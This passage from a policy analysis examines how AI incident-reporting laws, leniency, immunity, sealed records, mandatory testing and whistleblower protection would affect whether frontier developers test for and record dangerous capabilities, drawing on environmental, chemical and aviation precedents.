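| Leniency for self-reporting | Lowers D, because fines are smaller | The public, if companies take less care |
| Minimum testing duty | Raises L | Developers, who pay for the tests |
| Sealed record | Lowers D, because opponents see the record later or never | Injured people, who wait for evidence |
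| Whistleblower protection | Makes an unwritten finding more expensive | Developers, which must answer some unfounded claims |

### What Moran's bill would keep out of court

A use restriction bars people from using a report or record against the company that made it. Representative Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act, the U.S. House bill with the seven-day deadline, contains a broad use restriction. Nobody could use a developer's report as evidence in a lawsuit, prosecution or administrative case against that developer, or demand it in litigation discovery. The same protection would cover anything created "for the sole purpose of preparing or submitting" the report. Governments couldn't use the information to regulate the developer or take enforcement action against it, and the public couldn't get the report through freedom of information laws.

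There are three exceptions. Agencies may use the information to respond to a risk to national security or public safety, which would presumably let them ask a developer to delay a release. The Secretary of Commerce may use it to enforce the reporting duty. Finally, the developer remains liable for the underlying incident, conduct or capability if someone can prove the case with information obtained independently of the report.

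The words "sole purpose" leave most internal logs unprotected. The invented company's engineers use the day 0 test log to compare versions of the model, and its committee keeps minutes because it has to decide whether to release the model. The hospital's patients could demand both records and use them to prove the discovery date. The restriction might therefore do little to keep the company testing. If D is $100 million and $70 million of that comes from the logs, protecting the report still leaves D above $65 million.

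A company could get more protection by keeping bare scores in its ordinary log and putting the testers' names, their opinions and the time each person read the result in a separate file created only for the report. The patients would then get the scores but not the evidence of who had understood them. The bill doesn't require the company to keep its logs, so by the attack on day 50, the protected report could also contain the only written statement of the discovery date, and the patients would have to depend on the testers' memories.

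A defender of the restriction could reply that the company might never have written a frank report without it, so the patients lose nothing they would otherwise have had. That is a good argument for protecting opinions written for the report, but not for protecting dates and scores the company would have recorded anyway. A law could require developers to keep those facts in an ordinary log for a fixed period, and state that the use restriction doesn't cover the log. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act, a 2022 federal law, uses similar wording to protect reports but expressly leaves records made for other purposes open to discovery in litigation.

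It is also unclear how governments would prove that their evidence was independent. If a report prompted California's attorney general to ask for the company's test logs, the company could argue that the attorney general wouldn't have known to ask without it. Moran's bill doesn't settle who has to prove where the evidence came from. An agency could reduce the problem by separating the staff who read reports from the staff who bring cases, but the second group might then never learn that there was a case to bring.

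The bill's wording has odd results for companies too. It protects the developer, so it might not help an executive whom prosecutors charge personally, as they did in the Gree case. It also makes no exception for a developer that wants to show a jury its own report as evidence that it reported promptly. But sending results to the Secretary wouldn't waive attorney-client privilege, which removes one of the dangers that Eichen and colleagues described.

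The restriction doesn't help a company whose report is late. The Secretary could use the discovery date in the report to impose the bill's daily fines, so a company that finds an overdue result in its files has a reason to misstate the date or not report the result.

### Leniency for companies that report themselves

Kolt and colleagues suggest protecting developers from liability arising from their reports, with rules modelled on those in environmental and financial regulation. Environmental law is the most useful comparison because economists have measured the effects of its rules.

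The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) adopted its Audit Policy in 1995. Fines for breaking environmental laws generally have two parts, one based on the seriousness of the violation and one that takes back what the company saved by breaking the law. EPA waives the first part for a company that finds and reports its own violation and meets all nine of the policy's conditions. A company that meets every condition except finding the violation through a systematic process, such as an audit, gets a 75% reduction in that part, according to FedCenter, a government compliance website.

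The company must correct the violation, normally within 60 days, and prevent it from happening again. It must also report the violation within 21 days of discovering it, a deadline that EPA (2000) extended. According to EHS Daily Advisor, a trade publication, a violation is discovered when any officer, director, employee or agent has an objectively reasonable basis to believe it exists. If an AI law used the same test for dangerous capabilities, the invented company's 21 days would probably start with the rerun on day 4, and its report would be due on day 25, ten days before the release.

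The EPA gives no leniency for violations that a company finds through monitoring the law already requires. Copying that condition would cause trouble in an AI law that required capability evaluations, because the leniency wouldn't apply to the results of those evaluations.

Leniency also has a narrower use for AI. Having a dangerous capability isn't a violation, so a regulator could forgive only things like a late report or a broken promise in a safety framework. It couldn't stop injured people from suing, so leniency would lower only the part of D that comes from fines.

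Many states went further than the EPA by passing privilege and immunity laws, which the EPA opposed. Privilege laws keep a company's environmental audit out of evidence, while immunity laws waive the penalties for violations that the company reports. *Does Self-Policing Help the Environment?* (Stafford, 2005) covers about 9,500 hazardous waste facilities from 1992 to 2001. *Statutory Rewards to Environmental Self-Auditing* (Guerrero and Innes, 2008) compares toxic emissions from 93 industries across the 50 states from 1989 to 2003. The two emissions figures in each row of the table come from different models, the second of which accounts for the previous year's emissions.

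| State law | Change in the chance of a detected violation (Stafford) | Change in toxic emissions (Guerrero and Innes) |
|---|---|---|
| Audit privilege | Down 3 percentage points | Down 15.7% or 8.1% |
| Complete immunity | Up 1 percentage point | Up 11.7% or 4.5% |

In Stafford's study, a typical facility had a 21% chance of a detected violation without any of these policies. She estimated that state laws that reduced penalties without requiring an audit lowered this by 4 percentage points, and that the federal policy lowered it by 3. The federal policy's effect was statistically significant in only two of the EPA's ten regions, raising the chance in one and lowering it in the other.

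The two studies agree that results were better after privilege and worse after complete immunity. Guerrero and Innes suggest that both protections encourage companies to look for problems, but that complete immunity does more to weaken their reasons to prevent them. *Self-Policing Statutes* (2013), the published version of their paper, reached the same conclusion about both types of law.

The evidence against immunity is weaker than it first appears. Stafford marks immunity's effect on violations as statistically significant, but her estimate is about one and a half times its standard error, so it could easily be due to chance. Twenty of the 22 states with immunity laws also had privilege laws. Adding Guerrero and Innes's estimates for the two laws suggests that emissions were about 4% lower in a state with both than in a state with neither. Immunity apparently cancelled more than half, but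 not all, of privilege's benefit.

The evidence for privilege has gaps too. Stafford counted only violations that inspectors detected, and privilege may make violations harder to detect. Guerrero and Innes avoided that problem by measuring emissions, but companies report their own emissions. Neither study measured how often companies audited themselves, so more frequent auditing is a likely but unconfirmed explanation for the improvement.

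Stafford cites research by Alexander Pfaff and Chris Sanchirico, who found that the typical violation disclosed under the federal policy was minor, such as failing to file a required report. AI developers might similarly seek leniency for late paperwork and keep quiet about their most alarming results.

### How immunity can leave the danger in place

Broad immunity can backfire by removing a developer's financial reason to add safeguards. Suppose the developer in the calculation runs its test and finds the dangerous capability. Without safeguards, there is a 5% chance of $10 billion of harm, of which the developer expects to pay 30%. Its expected liability is $150 million, so it spends $60 million on safeguards.

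If a law limited a developer's share of the harm to 10% when it reports the capability, going without the safeguards would cost the developer $50 million, which is less than the safeguards cost. The developer would therefore report the danger and leave it in place. Any limit below 12% would have this effect.

The developer would be willing to test under this law. If the immunity also removed every other cost of having a dated finding, testing and reporting would cost the developer $15 million on average, half the cost of not testing. The public would still face $100 million of expected harm unless the government acted on the report. A legislature that judged the law by the number of tests or reports would think it had worked even if this expected harm had not fallen.

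The remedy is to protect only developers that deal with the danger. If the 10% limit applied only after a developer added safeguards, doing nothing would again cost it $150 million. The EPA's policy has a condition like this, and Guerrero and Innes note that state privilege typically ends if a company doesn't diligently correct a violation. An AI law would have to define an adequate correction, which is harder for a model than for a leaking drum. For example, restricting access might be enough on day 0, but not by the release on day 35.

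### A chemical amnesty and aviation's reporting system

A one-time amnesty can get companies to disclose old findings. Section 8(e) of the Toxic Substances Control Act requires chemical companies to tell the EPA immediately if they obtain information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a chemical presents a substantial risk. Like a duty to report dangerous AI capabilities, this requirement can apply before anyone is hurt. In 1991 the EPA offered to reduce penalties and cap each company's total if companies searched their files and handed over studies they should already have reported, and companies submitted thousands of them.

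The amnesty replaced an unpredictable penalty with a known one, which lowers D for a company that fears the worst. But it recovered studies that companies had already done, so it isn't evidence that leniency leads to more research. Repeating it would be risky because companies that expect another amnesty have a reason to delay reporting. The burden fell partly on people exposed to the chemicals in the meantime, and companies that had reported on time gained nothing. A new AI law could reasonably include one amnesty period at the start, so that developers could date and report their existing findings.

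Aviation has a permanent system in which NASA collects confidential safety reports from pilots, air traffic controllers and others on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates flying. If a pilot strays from her assigned altitude and reports it to NASA within ten days, the FAA normally won't fine her or suspend her licence, even if it learns of the mistake from another source and finds that she broke the rules.

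The pilot gets no such protection if she broke the rule deliberately, if the event involved a crime or an accident, or if it showed that she wasn't competent to fly. She also loses it if the FAA has found another violation by her in the previous five years. A rule with similar exclusions would protect an AI developer that overlooked an alert and reported it late, but not one that hid the result until after the release.

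NASA removes names from the reports and returns a date-stamped slip, which the pilot can use to prove she reported in time. An AI regulator could easily issue similar slips. Keeping reports anonymous would be harder, because there are thousands of pilots but only a few frontier developers. Anyone who read about a model that took 29 hours to break into a browser could guess OpenAI had made it. Kolt and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty, and recommend that suitably secure government bodies receive the names even if other developers and outside experts don't.

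Pilots also report mistakes they noticed while doing their jobs, but a developer has to pay for a test before it has anything to report. Aviation's experience is therefore better evidence about how to encourage reporting than about how to encourage testing.

### Requiring tests and regular reports

If the law requires a test, a developer that skips it can hardly claim in court that it didn't know what the test would have found, so L rises. When D is $100 million, testing costs the developer $37 million, and not testing costs it $1 million for each percentage point of L. Raising L from 30% to just above 37% would therefore be enough to make it test.

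Arnold and Llerena point out that companies have a reason to skip risk assessments, or do them less rigorously, if a law requires companies to report the results without setting a minimum standard for the assessments. A minimum standard could require a test before internal deployment and after each major phase of training, a set amount of elicitation, and a rerun within a few days of any score above the alert level.

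The amount of elicitation is the hardest part to get right. Suppose D is $100 million and the law requires a test but doesn't specify how thorough it must be. The developer can choose a thorough test that always finds the capability or a weak one that costs the same to run but finds it 30% of the time. The thorough test costs the developer $37 million on average, including safeguards and D. The weak one costs $35.6 million, because the developer is less likely to pay for safeguards or bear the cost of a finding, so it would choose the weak test.

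If courts treated a weak test much like no test, and L rose to 50% for a developer that missed the capability, the weak test would cost $49.6 million and the developer would prefer the thorough test. A duty to test therefore needs someone who can judge the quality of the tests.

Under the July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), licensed outside organizations would assess how the largest developers manage catastrophic risk, including risk from internal use. They would report at least every six months. Officials and the developer would receive each report at the same time, so the developer couldn't edit it first. The organizations would also have to describe any limits on their access. These rules wouldn't guarantee good elicitation, but a developer that relied on weak tests would have to explain them to an expert.

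Fixed rules can also go out of date. If a law named particular tests, developers would have to keep running them even after models had outgrown them, as Astra may have with two of its biology tests. Arnold and Llerena would let an agency update some of the details, within narrow limits.

Regular reports also help, because if every developer has to file one each quarter whatever it has found, filing doesn't signal a discovery. Arnold and Llerena add that, according to METR and similar organizations, regular reporting saves time and gives companies less reason to rush their tests before a release. The July text of the FRONTIER Act includes a federal version of the states' quarterly summaries of risks from internal use, though developers would still have to send a short notice of anything urgent.

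These reports would be more useful if they included negative results, with the dates of the tests and the effort spent on elicitation. A regulator could then notice if a developer spent 200 hours of expert time testing for hacking capabilities in one quarter and 20 in the next. Arnold and Llerena would also let companies anonymize and aggregate some reports, so that a company isn't punished for finding problems. Anonymizing and aggregating would hide such a drop, so they suit public reports better than reports to the regulator.

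Kolt and colleagues propose another way to make withdrawal expensive. Developers in a voluntary reporting system would pay a deposit and get it back gradually as long as they took part in good faith. If skipping the test meant losing the deposit, the developer in the calculation would test once the deposit exceeded $7 million, even if D were $100 million. A voluntary system can't force anyone to pay a deposit, but governments could require one from developers that want to sell to them.

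Developers pay most of the cost of a duty to test. The $5 million test in the example is a small expense for a company that can afford $60 million of safeguards, but it could be a serious burden for a smaller developer. A regulator could reduce that burden by running some of the tests itself.

### When to open a sealed record

A law could delay access to a record instead of restricting how people use it. The developer would give each entry to an outside holder, which would keep it sealed until one of several stated conditions was met. A private agreement wouldn't be enough, because a court can make a company produce documents it has the right to get back from someone else. A statute would have to establish the seal and also cover the developer's own copies.

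Delaying access to the records can be enough to keep a developer testing. Suppose D is $100 million if opponents see the record at once, and the developer discounts future costs by 10% a year. If every record opened after five years, D would be worth about $62 million today, just below the $65 million at which the developer stops testing.

If a record stayed sealed for a fixed period of five years, it would often open after the deadline for injured people to sue. The law could pause that deadline while the record is sealed, or let a judge open the record earlier.

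The second option also gives developers an incentive to fix what they find. If a judge could open a record only after a serious incident in which the model plausibly played a part, a developer could keep its records closed by preventing such incidents. Broad immunity weakens that incentive because it protects the developer whether or not it adds safeguards. Before opening a record, the judge could require a plausible claim, as the EU's product liability directive does.

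That condition wouldn't cover a developer that found a danger and did nothing, if by luck no harm resulted. A regulator should therefore be able to open a record if it has good reason to suspect the developer missed a reporting deadline. It could also open a few at random, to check that they contain real test results. The rest would open on a fixed date, unless officials decided the contents were still too dangerous to publish.

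Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, a developer that releases a model confidentially for security reasons could postpone its public report until it released the model on other terms, provided that it had already given the report to the government. The bill would also require developers to send officials the full text of anything they redact. In both cases, officials could later check whether the public version matched what the developer had written at the time.

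A government office that holds the sealed records and also enforces the law may find it hard to ignore what is in them, while a private firm that developers pay may be slow to open them. The records would also attract spies, since they would describe the most dangerous abilities of unreleased models. The holder could keep only the dates, scores and names, and leave the details of any attack or weapon in the developer's secure storage.

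Sealing an entry delays accountability, but companies should still give warnings promptly. If the invented company sealed its day 0 entry and told nobody, the government would learn about the model no sooner than it does now.

### Protecting the people who write the entries

Like companies, the employees who write the entries need protection. A tester who records a dangerous result may delay a release worth billions of dollars, and her manager may ask her to soften or remove the entry.

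*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo put nearly $2 million of his vested equity at risk in 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong agreement not to criticize the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. That June, he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns.

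Ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report violations of the law, and many of the risks that worried these employees weren't illegal. Building a model that can break into a hospital's network is also legal, so a warning about it from a tester at the invented company might not count as a report of wrongdoing. If the law required a discovery record, deleting or falsifying an entry would be a violation, and a tester who reported it would have a much stronger claim to protection.

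Retaliation is also difficult to prove. Sayidali and colleagues give the example of a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated to her concerns and gave a different reason, which she disputes. A timestamped entry would at least prove what an employee had objected to and when, though it wouldn't settle a dispute like this.

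METR lists whistleblower protections already in both California's SB 53 and the EU's code, and the National Law Review notes that California requires developers to set up internal channels for safety concerns. SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, if they reasonably believe that their employer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. This should cover most people who run capability evaluations, but it may not cover an engineer on another team who comes across a result, or an outside tester at a company like Irregular.

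Congress has not yet filled these gaps. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, included protections for employees, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The two representatives introduced the FRONTIER Act in July without those protections, although the bill would let any member of the public report an incident confidentially.

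A law on discovery records could more directly protect the people who write them. It could let employees and contractors add entries without a manager's approval and bar anyone from deleting them. Anyone who disagreed with an entry would add a dated correction underneath, so readers could see both. If a company dismissed someone within, say, 90 days of their making an entry, a court could presume retaliation unless the company showed another reason. Some employees who expected to lose their jobs might write alarming entries to protect themselves, so the company must have a fair chance to rebut the presumption.

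These protections also affect whether companies avoid recording what they find. A developer that tests and records almost nothing relies on its employees to keep quiet. If employees could safely describe what they had seen, leaving a finding unrecorded would be riskier for the developer, and keeping a proper record could become the better choice. A fine for missing records could have the same effect.

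Whistleblower protections, like heavy fines, could lead a developer to stop testing if having a dated record of its findings would be too expensive. Whistleblowers can reveal hidden test results only if the company ran the tests.
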